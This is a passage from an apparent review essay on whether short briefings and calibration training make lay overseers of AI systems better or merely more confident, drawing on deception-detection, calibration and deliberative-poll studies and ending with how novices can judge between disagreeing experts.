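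This evidence doesn't show what a course does, because these people may have formed their views without taking one. It still matters for a citizens' panel on AI because some members will arrive with firm opinions. If the organisers ask members how much they know and let the confident ones skip the introductory session, they may excuse some of the people who most need it.

### Training that made people worse

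Training can make people more overconfident even when what it teaches is false. In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong had 16 people either commit one of four mock crimes, such as shoplifting or a computer break-in, or do something similar but innocent. All had an incentive to deny wrongdoing under interrogation. Forty observers then judged whether the denials were true. Some had first been trained to use the verbal and nonverbal cues that police are taught to treat as signs of lying. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones.

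The training drew on a well-known interrogation manual. According to the manual, liars look away, cover their mouths when they speak and shift their posture unnaturally. Research on deception has not found any of these behaviours to be a reliable sign of lying, and an innocent person accused of theft may well look away and fidget too.

An untrained observer might have ignored a suspect looking away, but a trained one saw it as a reason to call the suspect a liar, and each further gesture gave her another reason. If she had done slightly better than chance before training by listening to the suspect's story, she would lose that advantage by watching the suspect's hands instead. Nobody told her which suspects had lied, so she couldn't learn from the exercise that the signs didn't work.

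The experiment had only 16 suspects and 40 observers, too few to show how large the damage usually is. Not all such training is harmful, either. Matsumoto, Hwang and colleagues (2012) taught police officers signs that earlier research had validated, and reported in *Positive Effects in Detecting Lies from Training to Recognize Behavioral Anomalies* that the training helped. But practice on the job may not repair bad training. Police believe that investigators can become highly accurate judges of truth and deception, but Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found little if any evidence for this.

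Signs that an AI's answer is wrong can be just as unreliable, or can stop working. A rater might learn from an old model's answers that wrong ones tend to be clumsily worded. If the next model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, she will approve its errors with more confidence than someone who never learned the rule.

### How does a zipper work?

People also overrate their understanding of things they have used for years. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. To test for it, researchers ask people to rate how well they understand something, such as a zipper, then explain step by step how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. Later researchers have found the same illusion in people's understanding of natural phenomena and mental disorders.

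Studies have not found this overconfidence for facts, procedures or stories. This may be because people can easily check whether they know a capital city or how to boil an egg by trying to recall it. With a mechanism, they can picture the parts and mistake that for knowing how the parts work together.

The housing officer from the earlier examples can probably tell whether she remembers how to override her software, but she is more likely to misjudge whether she understands why it ranks one family above another. A trainer could ask her to write down how the software gets from an application to a ranking, and she would soon notice the steps she couldn't fill in.

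The exercise takes little effort, but it has limits. Someone who understands the software well may also lower her rating after struggling to explain it, so a lower rating isn't always more accurate. An overseer might also become less confident that she understands the mechanism but remain just as sure of her verdicts on individual applications.

### When a briefing is likely to inflate confidence

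The danger is greatest when a briefing gives people enough to form an opinion but no way to find out that it is wrong. Even a briefing with no useful information can raise confidence. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. An experienced commercial pilot who had trained many others called the video "useless" as instruction, yet people who watched it became more confident that they could land a plane themselves. The researchers suggest that a difficult landing might have reminded viewers how little they could do. Vendors usually show their systems running smoothly, so a board would learn more about its own limits by watching the system fail on a case that none of its members had thought difficult.

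The order of examples also affects confidence. Cate, Jordan and Sanson had beginners guess the meanings of kanji, the characters used in Japanese writing. Those who started with easy ones thought they had done better and were more confident about future tasks, such as understanding a recipe. Teachers often start with easy examples to encourage students, which makes sense in a language class. A trainer who does this with overseers should include hard cases before the course ends.

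Those hard cases should probably come early. *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, by Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people who had become confident paid less attention to feedback and would give up less to get it. A trainee who has settled on a theory may therefore treat her first few mistakes as bad luck. Prompt feedback doesn't fully prevent overconfidence, since Sanchez and Dunning's participants became overconfident despite getting feedback after every case. The symptoms they had to learn were only a rough guide, and Kahneman and Klein argue that trustworthy judgment requires reliable cues as well as feedback.

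For that reason, the same two-day course could be safe for one part of a job and risky for another. The housing officer can check for missing second pages, but she has to judge whether a medical letter supports a claim, and the signs she relies on often mislead. A lecture with three memorable examples could easily make her more confident in those judgments without improving them.

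## Can people be taught in days to judge their own certainty?

If teaching people about a subject can make them overconfident, a trainer might also teach them to judge their own certainty, which psychologists call calibration training. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers 11 sessions. In each session, a participant answered 200 two-option general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. An experimenter then spent 5 to 10 minutes going over the participant's calibration curve and scores with them.

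The participants learned a good deal, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

### What the trained volunteers kept

Between three months and a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested 15 of these volunteers again with 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Their 1980 paper, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, compares the volunteers with 12 untrained people and with eight people who did research on probability judgments, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

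| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers rated as certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained volunteers claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group, and were rarely wrong when they did. The last row shows how far people's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions. It is the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the difference in accuracy. If someone gets 80% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, but their average confidence is 76% and 70%, the ratio is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3, where the ideal is 1. On this measure, the trained volunteers were no better than people without training.

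Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also doubted whether the trained group was better calibrated. The test questions were about as hard as those in the training, so a habit of moderate confidence happened to suit them. On an easier test, the same habit might have made the volunteers underconfident.

The researchers had read about overconfidence and overcorrected for it. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report by Perceptronics, which ran the project, calls their lower confidence a "technical correction" and describes them as no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people. That description doesn't match the original figures of 0.60 and 0.37, though even 0.60 is far from ideal. The report also says that intensive training with personal feedback reduces overconfidence, but warnings alone do not.

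### A graph or a lecture

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared personal feedback with teaching about the subject. In a two-hour session, 84 students who knew little about art history looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods.

The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes. In the first, each student spent 2 to 5 minutes with an experimenter, who explained the student's calibration graph and gave advice on improving it. The second group heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods and practised on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

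| Before → after | Own graph | Lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Easy slides: accuracy | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence | 4 → −2 points | 4 → 11 points | 5 → 2 points |

The students who saw their own graphs became less overconfident, mainly because they largely stopped saying 0% or 100%. They were no better at telling the periods apart. Students who heard the lecture did get better at this, most clearly on the hard slides, but on the easy slides their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake, because the lecturer had presented the features of each period as firm rules, and the students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much.

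Even so, the lecture improved the students' probability estimates more than the graph did. On the hard slides, the lecture group's Brier score fell from 0.287 to 0.233, and the graph group's from 0.293 to 0.259. An employer with time for only one lesson might therefore do better to teach the subject and accept some overconfidence, unless confident mistakes are especially harmful. Stone and Opel recommend both kinds of teaching, although no group in their experiment received both. The second test came straight after the training, and the graph group could keep their graphs and notes beside them.

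### Why being told "wrong" teaches so little

Dora is right about only 70% of the verdicts she gives with 90% confidence. Learning that one of them was wrong gives her little reason to change, since a well-calibrated person makes mistakes too. To discover that she is overconfident, she would have to remember how sure she was each time and count how often she was right. A calibration graph shows how often she was right at each level of confidence, so she doesn't have to keep count herself.

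The count also has to include enough verdicts. In ten verdicts at 90% confidence, a well-calibrated person will make three or more mistakes about 7% of the time by bad luck. Someone with Dora's 30% error rate will make no more than one mistake about 15% of the time, and so look well calibrated. Across all 60 of her 90% verdicts, Dora made 18 mistakes. A well-calibrated person would make about 6 on average, and would make 18 or more less than once in 10,000 times. Because people spread their answers over several levels of confidence, a trainer often needs 100 or more judgments to give useful feedback.

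Collecting 100 judgments for feedback is easy with slides, which Stone and Opel's students judged at five a minute. If a housing officer needs five minutes to check an application, 100 applications will take more than eight hours. The first useful feedback session could therefore take up half of a two-day briefing, and someone must already know the right answer to every case.

Feedback on single answers can help when it surprises people. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which participants tried five questions that looked easy but weren't. Those who learned how badly they had done were no longer overconfident on the next 30 questions and, if anything, were slightly underconfident. In a separate vocabulary experiment, learning the right answers made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

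*Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports a more lasting benefit. People who learned what inflation had actually been became less overconfident, and remained so after the feedback stopped. As in the 1980 training, more feedback did not help further. The feedback also reduced their tendency to forecast too high, but it made their forecasts more erratic, which in one experiment cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

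In the largest recent test, neither of two kinds of feedback improved people's calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities was larger and said how confident they were. People in one group learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, saw what percentage they had answered correctly. People in another group also received a score for each answer that depended on their stated confidence, and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident overall.

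The second group did receive a personal summary, so a summary alone may not be enough. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed the results with each person, and Stone and Opel had students repeat the advice back. That conversation may be what makes people change their answers. The older experiments may also have made the method look more reliable than it is, because they trained only a few dozen people between them.

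### Short courses for forecasters and analysts

Individual conversations take a lot of time, so researchers have looked for quicker methods. In the Good Judgment forecasting tournaments, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of hundreds of world events over three years, and some received training that took less than an hour. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to 1 point. The training helped with new questions about world politics, but people who volunteer to forecast for years are not typical lay overseers. The tutorials also taught several techniques at once, so it is hard to know which helped.

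Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, tested computer-generated individual feedback on people predicting baseball games. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, studied 153 business students who each made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The more demanding version of their app took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to make the groups comparable.

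In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and included 200 practice questions, with feedback on the analysts' answers and calibration. It also taught two techniques for checking one's confidence.

The first is an imaginary bet. Suppose an analyst says she is 80% sure of an answer. She asks herself whether she would rather win $1,000 if she is right or spin a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. She repeats this with the new number until she has no preference.

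The second technique is to assume that the answer is wrong and explain why. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had suspected that people mostly look for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen, so they tried something similar in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), asking participants to list reasons for and against each option before choosing. Perceptronics rated giving reasons against one's answer as the most effective way to improve judgments without training, but people who listed reasons for and against their answers in a later experiment in the same project did not improve.

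Before and after the course, Kelly and Mandel asked the analysts 40 questions about city populations. Half were true-or-false statements, and half asked for a range that the analyst was 90% sure contained the true figure. Average overconfidence across both kinds of question fell from 21 points to 1 point.

However, the average combines opposite errors. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course, and the course made them wider and better calibrated. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident but no better at monitoring their own judgment. The study had no untrained comparison group, but better self-monitoring should have raised confidence where it was too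 low.

This kind of shift can harm an overseer who didn't need it. Suppose she is right in 95 of 100 cases and is 95% sure each time. If a mistake is again as bad as ten calls to an expert, she is right to call nobody, and her five mistakes are as bad as 50 calls. If a course persuades her to say 85%, which is below the 90% threshold, she will refer all 100 cases, which is twice as bad as making the five mistakes.

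### Learning caution from an AI

The blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, from November 2026, tested whether people could become better calibrated just by watching an AI express uncertainty. The 300 novices first studied 40 example cells. They then judged 100 pictures and learned the true answer after each one. Next, they judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each of their own. Finally, they judged 180 pictures with neither feedback nor AI. The session took just under an hour on average, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

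Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, and knew how accurate it was. Only the display differed, with 100 people in each group:

- The first group saw the AI's original probabilities. The AI had learned from human judgments and expressed a similar degree of doubt, which was too cautious for such an accurate system.
- Another group saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the AI's accuracy. For more than 80% of the pictures, these were at most 10% or at least 90%.
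- The remaining group saw only the AI's verdict on whether the cell was a blast, a possible sign of cancer.

People's calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, but only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. Those probabilities had a calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.005 for the corrected ones, so the display that taught people best was the less accurate description of the AI.

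The verdict-only group's result also supports the doubts about right-or-wrong feedback. Verdicts that are right 94% of the time are almost as good as being told the answers, yet seeing 100 of them did not improve people's calibration.

Hegeman and colleagues estimated how much people exaggerated with a model that raises the stated odds to a power, α (alpha). Leaving out a small general lean towards one type of cell, the model is

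true odds = (stated odds)^α

An α of 1 means no exaggeration. In the cautious group, the average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. When someone claims 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1, an α of 0.29 means the true odds are about 1.9 to 1 (65%), and an α of 0.55 means they are about 3.3 to 1 (77%). These participants improved a good deal in an hour, but they were still much too confident when they said 90%.

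Hegeman and colleagues found no clear extra gain in discrimination, and they also checked whether people had learned which cells deserved more doubt. A statistical correction can undo a shift of every judgment towards 50%, but some improvement will remain if a person has learned to doubt the difficult cells in particular. Very little remained, and no more in the cautious group than in the others. The check was unplanned and relied on comparing curves on a chart, but like their other results, it indicates that participants had mainly picked up the AI's general caution.

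Li and colleagues (2025) found that a similar influence can do harm. According to Hegeman and colleagues' summary, people who made decisions with an AI shifted their confidence towards the AI's average confidence, and the shift persisted. Most had already been overconfident, and their calibration got worse.

The two studies' results are consistent if people tend to copy an AI's level of certainty, whether or not it suits them. But this tendency doesn't explain why the confident display in the blood cell experiment did not make calibration clearly worse. One possible reason is that nearly half of the participants' answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%, which left less room for them to become more extreme. Another is that participants saw the AI's prediction only after giving their own.

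An overseer often sees the AI's answer while she decides, as Li's participants did. If she works every day with a system that is usually right and sounds very certain, she may lose the caution she learned in a briefing. Hegeman and colleagues tested people in only one session, on one task, so they couldn't measure how long such caution lasts.

An employer could use cautious probabilities for practice and accurate ones at work. Hegeman and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate and telling people when a display has been altered for teaching. Showing cautious probabilities during real decisions could also make those decisions worse, since other research has found that people sometimes decide better when an AI's advice looks more certain.

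### Being less sure and knowing when to be sure

For an overseer like Dora, learning to be less sure can be worth the time. If training leads her to say 70% where she used to say 90%, she will refer all 100 of her cases instead of 40. Her total loss falls from the equivalent of 220 calls to 100, because her 18 confident mistakes no longer get through.

If the expert can take only 40 cases, the training won't help, because Dora still doubts the same 40 most. She will send those and catch the same 16 mistakes. To catch more, she has to learn which of her other 60 verdicts are wrong, and in these experiments calibration training has not taught people that. The art history lecture came closer, because it gave students better evidence about each slide. The equivalent for an overseer would be learning more about housing applications, or about [when a particular AI tends to be wrong].

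Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that someone might also adjust her confidence in two steps, first asking how sure she feels and then whether people find that kind of question hard. Neither of them had consciously done this, although both were more sensitive to difficulty than the average researcher in their study. A trainer with records of earlier trainees' mistakes could make the second step easier. If trainees are usually right about income figures but often misread medical letters, the housing officer could keep her confidence about the figures and lower it for the letters. She would not need 100 practice cases of her own to begin, though the trainer would still have to check that her mistakes resemble those of earlier trainees.

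## How have panels of briefed citizens performed?

Governments and companies that want advice from lay people usually brief them as a group. The members hear experts, discuss the subject and then give their views. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up the first citizens' panel in the United States to investigate DNA research.

### A hundred hours on recombinant DNA

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists cut and combine pieces of DNA, sometimes from different species. Critics feared that a dangerous new microbe would escape. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records part of the public hearing in June 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard scientists that most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople, and asked them to spell out their abbreviations.

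That summer the city council halted the research for three months and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to recommend a policy. The board's eight members were all Cambridge citizens, and its chairman was Daniel Hayes, a former mayor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977, the board found unanimously that the research could safely go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research. The council voted almost all the board's recommendations into law in February.

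Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a news report from the time, quotes scientists on both sides who admired the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the members had educated themselves very successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side, was also impressed. Wald's praise is stronger evidence because the board had decided against him.

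Meselson had one reservation. The board wanted all experiments in P3 laboratories, the second most secure of four grades, to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Meselson thought this precaution strict enough for P4, the highest grade. Hayes replied that some P4 experiments might later move down to P3 laboratories, and that the weakened strain would add safety with little burden on researchers. Hayes would have struggled to give such a reasoned answer to an expert's objection if he had only memorised the rules.

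But the board took this precaution from a University of Michigan study, and its other additions from other groups' reports. Its members chose among measures that specialists had already worked out, which is easier than designing them. A hospital board deciding what conditions to attach to the purchase of a diagnostic tool could do the same.

Nobody tested the members of the Cambridge board or asked how sure they were, so the case can't show how well they understood the science. The board also produced only one verdict, and a panel with a poor grasp of the subject can still get one decision right. Its members spent a hundred hours on the work, or twelve and a half eight-hour days, spread over several months. That gave them time to read and come back with new questions, so the case isn't a guide to what people can learn in a weekend.

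The geneticist George Church, who took part in the research at the time, later told The Harvard Crimson that people had worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. If the board did the same, a quiz on the testimony would not have revealed the gap, because members could have understood everything they heard and still missed a danger nobody had mentioned.

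### A weekend on crime

Deliberative polls provide better evidence of learning, because the organisers ask participants the same questions before and after the event. The first took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing what to do about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* that participants received a briefing booklet beforehand, then spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and politicians.

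The questionnaire included true-or-false statements about the legal system, which was relevant to the weekend's subject, and unrelated ones about British politics in general.

| Share who answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has Western Europe's largest prison population (true) | 49.7% | 80.0% |
| Britain has more prisoners serving life than the rest of the European Community together (true) | 20.3% | 58.0% |
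| A magistrates' court can hold a jury trial (false) | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Average for the four legal statements | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| Average for three general political statements | 50.3% | 48.8% |

The average over all seven statements rose from 52.0% to 61.7%. Luskin and colleagues left out a fourth political statement, about the electoral register, because it was close to a trick question.

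The poll had no randomly assigned control group, but the political statements serve as a rough substitute. If people had improved only because they had seen the questionnaire before or had become more willing to guess, they should have improved on those statements too.

The legal scores may exaggerate what people learned. Luskin and colleagues counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, so anyone who switched from "don't know" to a blind guess had an even chance of gaining a point. Nearly all the improvement also came from the two statements about prisoners, and a participant who came away with only the impression that Britain locks up more people than its neighbours would have got both right.

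Some of the learning happened before the weekend, because many participants started following news about crime and discussing it with family and friends in the weeks after they agreed to come. An employer who gives staff a two-day course with no notice shouldn't expect the same results.

The group's average opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions. Twelve of these were about punishment, and people became less punitive on all twelve. On four of five broad topics, those who knew more at the end had moved further in the same direction as the group. The difference was modest, and someone who got all seven factual questions right moved about 7 to 10% of the scale further than someone who got none right.

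Luskin and colleagues also checked whether participants had conformed to the people around them. Across 20 small groups and five topics, members' opinions became more alike in 53 of the 100 combinations and grew further apart in the rest. Discussion therefore doesn't always push people towards agreement. But participants in Manchester filled in their own questionnaires and had no need to agree, while the Cambridge board had to produce a joint report.

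### Reading or discussion?

The Manchester results don't show whether people learned from the booklet, the experts or each other. *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) compared reading alone with reading followed by discussion. In the summer of 2006, twelve members of the US House of Representatives held online sessions about immigration policy with small groups of their constituents. In each session, the constituents spent 35 minutes with the politician and 25 minutes chatting with each other.

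The researchers randomly assigned some people to read background material and attend a session, others only to read, and others to do neither. A week after the session, they asked everyone six factual questions about immigration. Compared with people who did neither, those who only read scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and those who also attended a session scored 0.61 higher. On a bell curve, reading alone would lift an average person to about the 60th percentile, and reading plus a session to about the 73rd.

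Most of the extra learning seems to have happened outside the sessions. In the average session, someone gave the right answer to only about two of the six questions, and participants did not clearly learn more when more answers came up. They were more likely than those who had only read to talk about immigration elsewhere, and to say that citizens have a duty to keep informed. Esterling and colleagues conclude that the sessions worked mainly by making people pay more attention to the subject in their own time.

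An employer might get some of this benefit by telling trainees in advance that they will have to question the software's vendor. The effect would probably be smaller, because few people outside a housing office talk about its ranking software, whereas immigration comes up in the news and among friends.

People who already knew a lot about politics did not gain more from the sessions than others, so organisers need not restrict a panel to the well informed. But participants' knowledge remained patchy. Before the experiment, 18% to 35% of people answered any given question correctly, which was close to guessing, and attending a session raised the chance of a right answer by at most about 20 percentage points.

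Only 37% of the people assigned to a session attended one, and those who did may already have been more interested in the subject. Esterling and colleagues used a statistical adjustment to try to account for this, but their results are still less certain than those of an experiment in which everyone takes part.

### A page written by a panel

Some panels brief other people. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 voters spend four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. They question supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in its guide for voters.

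*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined 13 experiments from Oregon and four other states, covering 10,872 voters who had not served on the panels. Some read a panel's statement, while others saw the official voter guide or nothing. All of them then judged whether claims about the proposal were true or false, and said whether they were confident or unsure.

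Voters who read the statement did better than those who didn't. Among white voters, for example, the share of answers that were both confident and correct was about 10 percentage points higher for readers, and among Hispanic voters it was about 7 points higher. People with little formal education gained as much as graduates.

These results don't show how much the panellists themselves had learned, because Ársælsson and Gastil did not test them. The results do suggest that after four or five days, ordinary voters can write a page that other voters learn something from.

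The experiments are unusual in recording confidence, but the main score combines it with accuracy. A confident right answer earns 2 points, an unsure right answer 1, "don't know" 0, an unsure wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. If a voter judges ten claims, gets seven right and is unsure about all of them, her average score is 0.4. If she then becomes confident in the same ten answers without learning anything, her score doubles to 0.8. But if "unsure" means 60% and "confident" means 100%, her Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.22 to 0.30.

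A higher score on this scale could therefore reflect more knowledge, more confidence or both. Researchers could use the same data to compare how often readers and non-readers were right when they felt confident. If readers felt confident more often and were right just as often when they did, the statement would have helped them without making them overconfident.

### Citizens' panels on AI

In 2022, researchers in Norway held a deliberative poll on whether public authorities should use AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants became more supportive after learning about three possible uses: deciding where to settle refugees, choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and deciding on parole.

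The researchers recruited 207 people by drawing names at random from the population register. According to Arnesen's policy brief *Enhancing public sector AI*, everyone received briefing material and spent five hours in online discussions and question sessions with experts. One group discussed AI, while a comparison group discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The averages below come from the study's supplementary material, with the knowledge scale reversed so that higher numbers mean more knowledge.

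| Before → after | Discussed AI (118 people) | Discussed carbon capture (89 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge of AI (1–5) | 2.39 → 2.78 | 2.15 → 2.16 |
| Support for AI in settling refugees (1–7) | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 |
| Support for AI in sick-leave meetings (1–7) | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 |
| Support for AI in parole decisions (1–7) | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 |

The middle of the support scale is 4, so the average participant went from slightly opposed to slightly in favour on the parole question. The comparison group barely changed, so outside news or repeating the survey is unlikely to have caused the shift.

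Arnesen and colleagues say the participants acquired more knowledge, but they measured this by asking people how well they thought they knew each subject. Atir and Dunning's GPS experiments showed that a short introduction can make people claim knowledge of terms that don't exist. The Norwegian participants may have learned a good deal in five hours, or may only have felt that they had. The researchers could have checked by adding factual questions to the survey and asking how well people knew an invented AI technique.

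Another Norwegian study, *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies* (Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues, 2026), looked more directly at how ready people are to give an opinion. Randomly selected people discussed five ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Discussion reduced "do not know" and "no opinion" answers to the main questions by 71%. But people's assessments changed significantly for only one technology, which they rated 0.29 points higher on a four-point scale.

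Transcripts show that participants discussed whether the technologies would work and what might go wrong, but said little about scale or how far the technologies could help to meet climate targets. They still became much readier to judge them. Tvinnereim and colleagues asked for assessments, which have no agreed right answer, so we can't say whether the extra confidence was justified. A 71% fall in an overseer's "don't know" answers would be worrying unless her accuracy had also risen, because answering "don't know" is how she refers difficult cases to an expert.

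Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 public consultation on proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes or informs decisions about people. Participants discussed the use of such software in employment, healthcare and housing, and the duties of the companies that develop and use it. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively.

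The lab's summary contains no scores for knowledge or confidence. The Colorado group is also small. If half of 52 randomly chosen people favour a rule, the true share in the state could easily be between 36% and 64%. With 202 people, the range would be 43% to 57%.

Other panels on AI have also focused on what people want. According to Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, a forum with Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They considered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Afterwards, participants viewed AI more positively, especially those who had known little about it.

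Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, took participants' high ratings of the Meta forum as a sign that it had made complex discussions accessible. The ratings show that people valued the event, but like any course evaluation, they are weak evidence of what anyone learned. In Switzerland, the 40 participants in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) produced 20 proposals, but the number of proposals doesn't measure how well they understood the technology.

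### What is acceptable and what is true

Deliberative polls are meant to find out what the public would think if it had better information and time to consider it, not to certify overseers. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a poll on climate and energy in which 962 Americans changed their views on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers tested whether Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together, whether the changes had identifiable reasons, and whether the experience affected how people later voted. These are sensible measures for a consultation, but a person could do well on all of them and still be unable to tell when an AI system is wrong.

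The Cambridge board had to judge how likely a microbe was to escape and how much risk residents should accept for the sake of research. The first was a matter of fact, and biologists knew more about it than the members did. The second was a matter of values, which biologists had no better claim to settle than anyone else in the city. The rule about weakened bacteria involved both, since it depended on how much safety the strain would add and whether that was worth the inconvenience.

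A panel can give a reasonable answer about values that rests on a mistaken belief about facts. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were cautious about medical and financial uses, but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They were entitled to set that condition, but whether it would protect anyone depends on how often users notice that an agent is about to make a mistake, which is a factual question that a vote can't settle.

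A panel might decide that a parole tool may wrongly label as dangerous at most 10% of prisoners who would not reoffend. Statisticians can explain what that limit would mean for public safety, but they can't prove that 10% is the right figure. Suppose a trial then includes 200 prisoners who would not reoffend, and the tool labels 30 of them dangerous. That is 15%, so the tool fails the panel's standard.

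The vendor might report only that the tool was right about 90% of all prisoners. An organiser could give panel members that report and the full results, then ask each member whether the tool meets the limit and how sure they are. This would test the members' understanding without judging their values, because the organiser would be checking their answers against a limit the members had set themselves.

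## How can a layperson tell which expert or briefing to believe?

That panel's members could spot the gap in the vendor's report because the organiser also gave them the full results. Lay overseers usually depend on others to tell them what a report leaves out, and the people who explain AI to them often disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways of deciding whom to believe. A layperson can try to settle the question herself, or she can judge how reliable each expert is. Trying to settle it herself is very unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

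### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one expert more than another. Suppose a hospital board is considering an AI that reads chest scans. Frida, the vendor's chief scientist, tells the board that the tool is safe. Georg, a university statistician, says it misses too many tumours. The board members have no opinions on this that they trust enough to check the experts against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of the two (including their qualifications), their interests, and their track records.

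Much of what Frida and Georg say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. The board can still watch how they argue. If Georg answers each of Frida's points and she never answers his, Goldman thinks the board has some reason to believe that Georg knows more. A board can arrange such an exchange in an afternoon. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

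Qualifications are the quickest thing to check. They show that other experts once approved of Frida's training, so they are only as reliable as those experts' judgment.

A layperson can also easily ask about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may arise because companies mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, but the gap is large enough to make Frida's salary relevant. Asking about interests is less useful if Georg sells a rival tool, and it doesn't help at all if everyone in the field has the same interest. Goldman notes that a research community may overstate its findings to outsiders to win funding. Even AI researchers who agree on little might all gain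 if a board thinks the technology is more powerful than it is.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't check a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. The board can't tell today how many tumours the tool will miss, but it can ask what Frida predicted for the first hospitals that bought it, then call those hospitals and ask what happened. That takes a few days if the hospitals kept count of missed tumours.

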